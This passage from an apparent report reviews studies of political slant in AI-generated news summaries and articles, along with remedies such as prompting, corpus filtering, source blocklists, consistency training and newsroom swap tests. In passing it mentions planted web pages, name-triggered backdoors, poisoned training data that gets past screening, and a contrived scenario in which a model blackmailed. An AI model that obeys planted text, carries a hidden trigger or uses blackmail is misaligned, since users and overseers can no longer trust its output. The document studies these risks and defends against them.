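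- **Milder version:** The mayor and the auditors disagree about whether the bus service makes a profit.

The milder version is accurate, and a judge would probably rate it as more neutral. But it presents a settled question as open, which journalists call false balance. It would pass the sentence check in the browser audit, which tests only whether the article supports each sentence of the summary, not whether the summary includes the article's main finding.

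Edge's summaries contain a real, though less extreme, example of softening. Comet reported that an article called it misleading to blame Trump for something, while Edge said the article discusses whether Trump was responsible and argues that the criticism oversimplifies key facts. Edge kept the article's argument but used milder words. The slant rating is the same whether the article was a weak opinion piece, in which case the milder wording protects the reader, or had strong evidence, in which case the wording makes its conclusion sound less certain than it is.

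The ratings can also exaggerate how much a browser has toned down the slant. GPT-5.2 was instructed to ignore views that a writer only quotes or describes, so a summary that begins "the article argues that" may count as neutral even though it passes the whole argument on to the reader. Attributing the argument in this way is good practice when summarising an opinion piece, but it doesn't remove the slant.

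The browsers' uneven treatment of praise and criticism would be reasonable if they kept criticism because it contained facts and dropped praise because it consisted of favourable wording. A careful editor would do the same, and equal rates for both parties would then be the wrong target. Xia and colleagues read 20 articles, and what they found suggests this explanation holds for the browsers in general, though not for Edge. A larger test would have to establish the facts of each story first, then check which of them appear in the summary.

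## Why careful instructions do not remove slant

A reporter who knows about these problems can ask for neutral wording, both sides of the argument and no invented facts. Such a prompt helps, but it only narrows the range of articles the model may write. Many different articles about the same event can be accurate and properly sourced, so even a strict prompt leaves many choices open, and the model's training determines those choices.

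In symbols, a model gives every possible article y a probability

p(y | prompt; θ),

where θ again stands for the model's weights. The reporter chooses the prompt, but training has already fixed θ. Suppose that an assistant with no special instructions opens the Eastmere story with the riders' version in 42% of drafts, the plain version in 30% and the deficit version in 18%, and gets the vote count wrong in the remaining 10%. The reporter then tells it to take every figure from the minutes, and the model obeys perfectly. The drafts with the wrong count disappear, and in the simplest case the others grow in proportion:

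| Opening | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Riders' version | 42% | 46.7% |
| Plain version | 30% | 33.3% |
| Deficit version | 18% | 20% |
| Wrong vote count | 10% | 0% |

The riders' version is 2.3 times as likely as the deficit version both before and after the instruction. Both versions are accurate, so an instruction about accuracy does not favor either one.

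A request for neutrality does target the balance between the versions. Its effect on any two of them, A and B, takes the form

odds of A against B with the request = odds without the request × w.

The factor w measures how much more closely the model associates the request with A than with B. If the model associates both versions equally with neutral reporting, w is 1 and the odds don't change. To make the riders' and deficit versions equally likely, w would have to be 3/7, and a smaller value would make the deficit version more likely. The reporter supplies the word "neutral", but its effect depends on w, which also comes from training.

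The request may still work, because a well-trained model might have about the right w for most stories. But the reporter can't tell from the prompt whether it has worked, so somebody has to measure the output, for example with paired prompts that swap the two sides.

### A tilt that one article cannot reveal

Reading the finished article may not reveal the slant either. Suppose that an article involves 12 choices that the prompt does not cover, such as whether to write "imposed" or "approved", whom to quote first and whether to mention the protest in the headline. Both options are acceptable each time, but one favours the riders and the other favours the council. To use invented numbers, a balanced writer would favour the riders half the time, and a model with a modest slant might do so 60% of the time. This small difference would add up over many choices.

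| | Balanced writer | Slanted model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of choices favouring the riders, per article | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Standard deviation per article | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Share of articles with eight or more such choices | 19% | 44% |
| Expected number of such choices in 1,000 articles | 6,000 | 7,200 |

In a single article, the gap of 1.2 choices is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.7. An editor who finds eight choices favouring the riders learns little from it, because a balanced writer would make at least eight such choices about one time in five. Over 1,000 articles, or 12,000 choices, a balanced writer's total would have a standard deviation of √(12,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 55, so the model's excess of 1,200 is about 22 standard deviations. Chance can't explain an excess that large, but an editor who reads the articles one at a time may never find one to reject.

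The calculation assumes that the choices are independent, but in real articles they are not. A draft that opens with the protest will probably quote a protester soon afterwards. At the extreme, the first choice would determine the other 11, and about 600 of the 1,000 articles would favour the riders throughout, compared with about 500 from a balanced writer. That is still an excess of about six standard deviations, although such one-sided articles would be much easier to spot. The calculation also assumes that the articles are independent of each other, which 1,000 rewrites of one agency report would not be, and that the tilt runs in the same direction. A model might show no overall slant if it favoured riders in stories about fares but councils in stories about housing.

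More detailed instructions leave fewer choices open to the model. If the newspaper's house style settles five of the 12 choices, the excess falls from 1.2 to 0.7 choices per article. A prompt that settled all 12 would remove the slant, but the reporter would have to do much of the article's writing to produce it.

### Quotations that changed sides

*Fair or Framed?* (Yoo and Shin, 2025) tested how models respond to an explicit instruction about accuracy. Seven models wrote 10,850 articles on 31 political topics, such as the minimum wage. For each article, the model received ten interview statements, and the number of left-leaning speakers varied from one to nine. The prompt told the models to reproduce any exact quotation word for word and to mark any paraphrase clearly.

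GPT-4o then compared each speaker's quotation in the article with the original statement. Depending on the model, 33% to 38% of quotations put the speaker on the opposite side, so an opponent of a higher minimum wage might appear as a supporter. The last two columns show how often this happened to each side's speakers, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Picked the left-leaning statement in a forced choice | Left-leaning articles | Right-leaning articles | Left-leaning speakers reversed | Right-leaning speakers reversed |
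|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92% | 51% | 37% | 35% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 49% | 47% | 32% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 93% | 49% | 46% | 34% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 97% | 49% | 46% | 33% | 36% |
| Mistral Small | 49% | 51% | 45% | 31% | 36% |
| Mixtral | 73% | 48% | 41% | 31% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32 billion) | 95% | 62% | 35% | 23% | 45% |

In six of the seven models, the reversal rates for the two sides differ by only two to seven percentage points, so these models misrepresented left-leaning speakers nearly as often as right-leaning ones. Only the DeepSeek model misrepresented one side much more often than the other. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models can fail to follow a plain instruction than that their failures favour one side.

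The rule against altering quotations also conflicted with other parts of the prompts. The system prompt described the model as a reporter who "does not strive for neutral coverage", and the user's prompt allowed it to "rewrite statements to fit your stance". Some of the reversals may therefore have been paraphrases that distorted a speaker's view without breaking the rule on exact quotation. No responsible newspaper would write such a prompt, and Yoo and Shin acknowledge that a different role might have produced different results.

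For the same reason, another of their findings does not show how models respond to requests for neutrality. When the speakers were evenly divided, only 11% of the articles counted as neutral on average, but the prompt had invited the models to take a side. The scoring also made neutrality rare, because only a total of zero counted as neutral. The headline and the conclusion each scored −2, 0 or 2 points, and each quoted speaker scored −1 or 1, or −3 or 3 after a reversal. An article that quoted three people could never total zero, however fair it was, because three odd scores and two even ones always add up to an odd number.

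The statements were synthetic too, since GPT-3.5 wrote the originals and then reworded them as interview answers. GPT-4o judged all of the articles, including its own. It agreed almost perfectly with two human raters on a sample of 150 articles, but one model had written the whole sample, and all of it was about immigration. The seven models are also old, so a current assistant may not reverse a third of its quotations.

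The differences between the models are harder to dismiss, because all seven received the same prompts. The DeepSeek model sided with a left-leaning minority of speakers about 25 percentage points more often than with a right-leaning minority, while GPT-4o showed no clear difference. That gap must come from the models, which is what we would expect from the probability argument when a prompt leaves the choice of side open.

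### Asking for an unbiased headline

Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025), in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, used prompts that a journalist might type. They collected 14 news reports on Donald Trump's false claim in a September 2024 debate that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets, and had five models write headlines for each report.

The researchers varied the instruction in 12 ways. The plainest version was "Write a headline for this news article". Others asked for a headline that was "clear, unbiased" or "factual, informative", for the Associated Press's style, for a summary, or for a combination of these.

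Across all the instructions, 53.3% of the headlines stated that the claim was false and 28.2% cast doubt on it indirectly, for example by reporting that Ohio's leaders denied it. The other 18.5% left it uncorrected, as in "Trump Renews Claim Haitian Migrants in Ohio Are Eating Pets". This share ranged from 12.8% for GPT-4o to 24.8% for LLaMA 4 Maverick.

Raman and colleagues pooled the results for all 12 instructions, so their figures don't show whether the word "unbiased" made a difference. Every headline written under a "clear, unbiased" instruction could have corrected the claim, and the overall figure would be the same if about 28% of headlines written under the other eight instructions had failed to correct it. The researchers also found that each model wrote similar headlines for a given report whichever instruction it received. This suggests that the wording mattered little, but a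 single word such as "false" can change what a headline tells readers without having much effect on measures of similarity.

The 18.5% figure is approximate because the researchers labelled the full set of headlines with a keyword program that matched their own labels 79% of the time. They also counted some headlines as failures because the article was mostly about something else, such as how the mayor of another Ohio town was managing its growing Haitian population. The study covered only one false claim, which journalists had already debunked, so correction should have been easier than usual.

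None of the 12 instructions mentioned ethnicity, so the models were left to choose whether to include it in headlines. All five named the immigrants' ethnicity more often than the original headlines had, by 58 to 69 percentage points. Naming the group may be more precise, but it may also draw attention to ethnicity in a story about a racist rumour. The reporter would have to notice the pattern before thinking of an instruction to prevent it. In contrast, the models seldom changed a headline's political lean. They significantly strengthened the original lean in 3.0% of cases and reversed it in 0.2%.

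### Telling a model to remove slant

A newsroom could also ask a model to remove slant from a finished text. Schlicht, Altiok and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in *Pitfalls of Conversational LLMs on News Debiasing*. They gave three chatbots 50 biased sentences from American news sites and asked for unbiased versions "without changing its semantic meaning". For comparison, they used T5, an older model they had trained on neutrality edits from Wikipedia. Two professional news editors graded the results.

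| Model | Fully unbiased | All facts kept | Meaning fully kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 86% | 16% | 26% |
| ChatGPT | 84% | 38% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 62% | 24% | 26% |
| T5 | 34% | 78% | 82% |

The chatbots usually removed the bias as instructed, but they failed to follow the other half of the instruction because they also dropped facts, altered the meaning or toned down language that wasn't biased. For example, GPT-4 changed a remark that a person carrying a gun has "the ultimate power of force" into one about "a significant level of potential force". T5 kept more of the facts and meaning but left much more of the bias in place. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the percentages are only of historical interest, but the goals of removing bias and preserving content still conflict.

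It reappears in *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026), the study of rewritten headlines and conservative readers. In its first experiment, the model o3-mini had to replace emotional words in ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning broadcaster, with milder synonyms. It changed "attack" to "criticism" and "a license to discriminate" to "a permission to discriminate". The 176 conservative participants trusted the two versions about equally, with a difference of 0.05 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.17).

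In the second experiment, o3-mini could restructure the sentences. It changed the statement about discrimination into a report that the policy was "viewed as permitting discrimination". Trust rose by 0.37 points among conservatives and 0.16 among liberals.

But the second prompt asked for text that suited "a conservative communication style" rather than neutral text, so the experiment shows that a model can adapt a slanted headline to a new audience, not that it can remove the slant. Reviewers who compared the headlines side by side also saw a changed factual claim in 38.1% of their judgments of the deeper rewrites, up from 24.0% for the word swaps. For example, the phrase "viewed as" turns an assertion into an opinion without saying whose it is.

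Feroz and Kunst also had six models simulate the participants, using each person's age, politics and other details. In the word-swap experiment, the simulated readers rated the new headlines as less biased by 0.24 to 0.44 points, depending on the model, while the real readers showed no significant change. In the second experiment, o3-mini's simulated conservatives gained 0.54 points of trust, while the real conservatives gained 0.37. In the 2024 test, the models' grades agreed with the editors' little better than chance, and the models tended to give top marks for preserving facts where the editors gave low ones.

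Huang and colleagues tested four prompts that asked medium-sized open models for fair summaries of several news articles. One prompt gave a direct instruction, another gave the model the role of a fair summariser, a third set out steps for representing each viewpoint, and the last supplied each publisher's political leaning.

The prompts changed the share of neutral sentences and the balance between political sides, but a prompt that helped one model could do little for another or make it worse. The step-by-step prompt was the most consistent. Telling the models the publishers' leanings made the summaries worse. None of the prompts much changed how closely the summaries matched the source articles' tone towards the most prominent people and organisations.

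All three model families also mentioned fewer of the people, places and organisations in the source articles when the prompt asked for fairness. Leaving people out can make a summary more balanced, but those people may be why one side of the story matters. The researchers suspect that tone towards particular people is too deeply embedded in the model for a prompt to change, but they did not test this.

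### What a prompt can achieve

Instructions do affect the slant of a summary. In the experiment by Kennedy and colleagues, the judge labelled 89% to 97% of the requested centrist summaries as centrist, depending on the model. The instruction doesn't account for all of this, because many of the models drifted to the centre even when the prompt asked for a side, and the judge tended to overuse the centrist label. But the requests for partisan summaries also had large effects, which a general drift to the centre can't explain. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge labelled 84.5% of the requested left-wing summaries as left and 61.3% of the requested right-wing ones as right. How well the instruction works therefore depends on the side, which means that w, in the terms used earlier, differs for the two sides.

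Supplying material can reduce slant more than asking for balance does. The forced-choice column in the table of seven models shows how often each model picked one of two opposing statements with nothing else to go on. GPT-4o picked the left-leaning one 98% of the time. When it wrote articles from ten supplied statements, 49% leaned left and 47% leaned right. The two tasks are not directly comparable, since a forced choice turns even a slight preference into a large majority. The statements also favoured each side equally often over the whole experiment, so a model that followed the majority of speakers would have produced an even split. The result still favours the prompt, because GPT-4o's articles largely reflected the material it received.

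The bushfire experiment also supports this, since the false arrest claim disappeared once the prompt explained the legal terms. The browser summaries that Xia and colleagues audited are further evidence, since they start from a complete article and soften slant more often than they add it. Pasting in the minutes, the accounts and quotations from both sides should therefore reduce slant more than asking for a "neutral" article, because supplied facts settle some of the choices that a general request leaves to the model. The reporter's selection still matters, since notes taken mostly among the protesters will produce an article that favors the riders.

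General requests have had mixed results. Dai and colleagues found that they tended to strengthen the leftward lean in citations, and Long and colleagues found that different instructions hardly affected the choice of missing-person cases.

A prompt that works for one model may not work for another. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) scored four frontier models' responses to about 3,000 political prompts on source quality, accuracy and neutrality, using standards developed with experienced journalists, policy experts and intelligence analysts. The models had different weaknesses in these areas. The prompts came from online discussions, experts and software, and most didn't request articles, so the scores don't measure how well newsroom instructions work. But a newsroom that writes its instructions to correct one model's faults would have reason to retest them after switching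 models.

### Instructions the reporter cannot see

So far, the argument has assumed that the reporter writes the whole prompt. In practice the model also receives the operator's system prompt and any pages that its search tool fetches, some of which may be planted. The earlier formula therefore has more conditions than the reporter controls:

p(y | system prompt, reporter's prompt, fetched pages; θ).

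If the operator has asked for an upbeat tone in local stories, the reporter's request for neutrality conflicts with an instruction the reporter has never read. A more careful request might override that instruction, but the reporter doesn't know what to counter. The reporter's own prompt can also introduce slant, because the name of the person in the story may trigger a backdoor.

The operator may not know about a change either. In May 2025, xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

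## What reduces the problem beyond the prompt

Users of Grok could not know that its instructions had changed, and only xAI could change them back. Developers, operators and editors can reduce slant in ways that a reporter's prompt can't.

### Cleaning the corpus

Anyone can audit a public archive. DFRLab found the Pravda pages by searching Common Crawl, and it recommends such audits so that developers can filter out propaganda before training. It thinks smaller developers and makers of open models need these audits most, because they rely more on public data and are less likely to check it rigorously. But only the developer can filter the training data, and if the data is private, outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer has done so.

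An auditor also needs to know which sites to look for. Li and colleagues compiled 1,183 web addresses for 640 state media outlets, with seven grades of state control. A developer who removed every controlled outlet would lose less than 0.2% of English pages but about 10% of Uyghur pages, and Uyghur already has little text online. Removing these pages also wouldn't bring back the independent outlets that have blocked crawlers. The developer would have to get their reporting some other way, such as by paying for it.

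Tilde's developers removed sites sanctioned under EU law from the training text, which they regard as a legal obligation, not an editorial choice. According to *TildeOpen LLM*, they knew of no one who had previously filtered out Russian state propaganda in this way. They also chose to delete whole topics from the Russian text, a much blunter measure.

A list of addresses can't catch text that other sites have copied, and most of the Chinese state text that Waight and colleagues found was copied in this way. Filters can score the text itself instead, but *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score on an educational filter enough to get it into the corpus. Graf and colleagues added a filter for duplicate documents, but it didn't change how many planted comments survived.

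Filtering training data makes an attack harder, but a developer can't treat a filtered corpus as clean. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, showed that harmful training data can pass safety screening. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, a summary of their work on backdoors, warn against auditing a data set in isolation, since clean text can strengthen a backdoor.

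### Excluding or labelling sites in search

Retrieval is easier to correct, because an operator can block a site. For some sites, operators already have a legal list. The EU blocked RT and Sputnik shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Yet Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots still gave users access to content from sanctioned Russian outlets, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

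GDI proposes a broader, regularly updated list of sites attributed to hostile states, and tested a version with 191 sites on Claude. The listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list, and for only one with it. But the list had no measurable effect on whether Claude agreed with the false or contested claims. Claude agreed in 10 of 34 answers in one condition and 13 of 34 in the other, a difference of about 9 percentage points. If we treat the answers as independent, the margin of error is about 22 points, so the test could have missed a substantial improvement or harm.

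Blocking listed sites will probably have a modest effect. The same claims may appear on sites that aren't on the list, as Tonneau and colleagues found. If data voids are the main cause, as *LLMs grooming or data voids?* argues, blocking a site also leaves the void unfilled. The assistant then has to say it found no reliable source, or somebody has to publish one.

NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) makes the much stronger claim that such safeguards can "completely" detox infected models. NewsGuard sells ratings of news sites, and GDI's result is also a reason to be sceptical. A site's claims can still appear in the answer after the site is removed from the results.

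An operator might instead try to balance the sources. Li and colleagues asked four older models which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to, in the languages of the countries involved. The answers were more consistent across languages when the search tool fetched state media from every country with a claim than when it fetched only state media from the country whose language the question was in. But they moved further from Wikipedia's account. Wikipedia is an imperfect standard for a territorial dispute, but the result suggests that balancing unreliable sources can make answers more consistent without making them more accurate.

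Someone also has to decide what goes on any list. Courts can review a legal list, and the EU's General Court upheld the measures against the Russian outlets. A private group can act faster, but it may lack such a check and may itself become a political target. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) reports that its chief executive, Clare Melford, was banned from travelling to the United States under an immigration policy. A federal court stayed the policy in 2026.

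Classifications can also change. In 2025 the database that Li and colleagues used moved the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, from independent to state-controlled. Applied to the whole archive, the new label covers about 9 million English pages, many published years before the change. The database also classes Al Jazeera as state-controlled, so an operator who blocked every state-controlled outlet would lose Voice of America and Al Jazeera along with RT. If all assistants shared one list, a mistake on it would affect all of them.

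Labelling is less drastic, because the assistant can still use the page but tells the reader who controls it. GDI accepts citing a state outlet if the answer names the source and gives context. In GDI's audit, among answers that repeated the claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60% and Mistral in 20%. Assistants can evidently do this, but not yet reliably. A reporter would also have to carry the label over into the article.

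### Training a model to treat both sides alike

The effect of the word "neutral" in a prompt depends on the model's training, so a developer can improve it for every user at once by changing that training. The obvious method, deleting slanted examples from the post-training data, may not be enough. Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that deleting examples often works surprisingly poorly. In their experiments, two unwanted behaviours disappeared when a different model wrote the answers to a small set of prompts, but not when the researchers dropped those prompts. The behaviours were confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario, so political slant may respond differently.

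Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) reward a model for being both balanced and helpful in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They want to reduce what they call covert political bias, which comes from small choices of wording and emphasis. For example, "The fare rise will close the deficit, but riders will pay more" contains the same facts as "Riders will pay more, but the fare rise will close the deficit". Either sentence is defensible, so the researchers look for a pattern across answers about matched subjects.

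Their test uses 50 pairs of subjects with similar roles on the left and the right, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. The prompts ask how good, bad, right or wrong each subject is, with five wordings of each question. This gives 50 × 4 × 5 = 1,000 pairs of prompts. A language model then judges the answers in two ways.

For the tone score (Sentiment Consistency), the judge reads both answers in a pair together, looks for 38 techniques, such as attaching caveats to only one side, and rates the pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. For the help score (Helpfulness Consistency), it reads each answer separately and rates it as unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful. The researchers average each set of ratings into a percentage, and higher is better.

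A model that met every request with the same cautious overview would score well on even tone but give little help. One that adopted whatever view the prompt invited would score well on helpfulness, but its answers would be slanted. The researchers therefore trained the model on both goals at once, with about 500 prompts for each.

The prompts for help ask how good or bad a particular position or person is, and the reward rises with the substance of the answer. The prompts for tone simply say "Tell me about" a topic. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one answer with a hidden left-wing slant and another with a hidden right-wing slant. During training it placed the model's own answer on a five-point scale between them, with the highest reward at the midpoint. It also rated how helpful the answer was, and the reward was

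reward = points for balance × points for help.

The table shows the possible results, with the points for each rating in brackets.

| | Unusable answer (0) | Sits on the fence (1) | Substantive answer (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong slant (1) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Mild slant (2) | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Balanced (4) | 0 | 4 | 12 |

Multiplying the points prevents a model from earning a reward for balance alone, because a balanced but unusable answer gets zero. If the researchers had added the points, that answer would have earned 4, as much as a substantive answer with a strong slant.

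They used this method on Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and had GPT-5.5 judge the results.

| Model | Tone score | Help score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before the training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after the training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with instructions to be even-handed | 50.8% | 52.4% |

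The training raised both of Qwen's scores above those of every commercial model in the test. The last two rows show the effect of a prompt. Phan and colleagues gave Claude the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website. The instructions made Claude more cautious, raising its tone score by 11.5 points but lowering its help score by 11.9. Claude and Qwen are different models, so the comparison doesn't prove that no prompt could improve both scores.

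The help score averages the help given to both sides, so it doesn't measure whether a model helps them equally. GPT-5.5's 76.3% could mean equal help for each side, or 100% for one and 52.6% for the other. For the trained model, which scored 95.1%, the gap can be at most about 10 points. A separate test compared how models handled opposing requests. Qwen improved from 82% to 98% on that test, while GPT-5.5 scored 90%.

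One objection is that a language model decides what counts as balanced. Phan and colleagues had three other models judge the answers too. The trained Qwen's tone score varied between 45.2% and 61.5% depending on the judge, but its average of the two scores was the highest under all four. The improvement is therefore unlikely to come from one judge's bias, although all four could share a bias. The midpoint used in training also depends on the two slanted answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. If one was further from the centre, the midpoint would be off-centre too, and the trained model would learn to treat it as balanced. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this and have not tried slanted answers written by people.

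Another objection is that equal treatment can be inaccurate when the evidence favours one side. Phan and colleagues reply that their training affects only the contested gap between left-wing and right-wing framings, not consensus positions. They count false balance among their 38 techniques, and they accept that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus. One alternative they suggest is aiming for the views of a representative citizens' assembly.

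The reply describes what the training is meant to do, but the two scores measure tone and help, not whether the model stayed accurate. A judge that rewards the midpoint would also have to identify which questions the evidence has settled. The prompts were requests for descriptions and arguments about mostly American subjects, so it is unclear how well the method would work for news. On prompts for a paragraph, the format closest to an article, Grok 4.1 Fast scored better on tone than the trained Qwen, at 70.0% against 64.8%.

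### Checks that a newsroom can make

A newsroom usually can't retrain a commercial model, but it can check the drafts. Quotations are a good place to start, because software can flag any quoted words that don't appear in the recording, minutes or statement they supposedly came from. Somebody still has to check who said the words and in what context, since correct words can be attributed to the wrong speaker, a common fault in the browser summaries. Paraphrases also need to be checked against the source, because they can reverse a speaker's position without any quotation marks to draw attention to it.

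Ordinary editing doesn't catch everything. Russell and colleagues found invented claims in articles that newspapers had already published. Slant should be even harder to catch, because a single article may not reveal it. An editor could estimate how much slant colleagues miss by mixing deliberately slanted drafts into a training exercise and counting how many they flag.

Running the same notes through two models also helps. If one draft opens with the protest and the other with the deficit, the editor can see the choice. This won't reveal a slant that both models share. A newsroom should not let a model grade its own draft, because models overrate their own rewriting. It should also repeat its tests after every update, because newer versions are not always more even-handed. The average of the tone and help scores was 64.7% for GPT-5, 43.0% for GPT-5.2 and 57.2% for GPT-5.5.

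A newsroom can use a swap test to find out whether a model favours a party. Suppose Eastmere's council has two parties, Harbour and Hill, and Harbour proposed the fare rise. The newsroom makes a second copy of the notes and swaps the party names, so that Hill proposed it, then has the model write an article from each copy. An editor replaces the names in both articles with "the proposing party" and "the opposing party". A colleague who doesn't know which article is which then picks the one more favourable to the proposing party. If the names make no difference to the model, then over many stories the colleague should pick the article written from the original notes about half the time.

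The number of stories depends on how small a preference the newsroom wants to detect. Suppose the Harbour version really wins 60% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no preference, the newsroom needs

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194 pairs.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. With 194 pairs, the result counts as a preference if the Harbour version wins at least 111 times or at most 83 times. Smaller preferences take many more pairs to detect:

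| True share of wins for one party | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |

The pairs must be independent, so they should come from 194 different stories rather than 194 rewrites of the fare story. The newsroom needs more pairs if the readers often see no difference. The search tool should be off, because fetched pages could reveal which party really made the proposal. For the same reason, recent local stories are better than famous ones that may be in the model's training data.

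The swap test avoids part of the problem with equal treatment, because the facts in both sets of notes are the same and only the names change. It could also expose a backdoor triggered by a politician's name, if the test includes that name. But it works badly when a party's identity is part of the story, since exchanging Democrats and Republicans in a report on abortion may make the report implausible. It also can't detect a slant that has nothing to do with the names, such as a consistent preference for the riders' version.

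A newspaper group or a software supplier could manage this work. One person could read the 388 articles, at 400 words each, in about ten hours.
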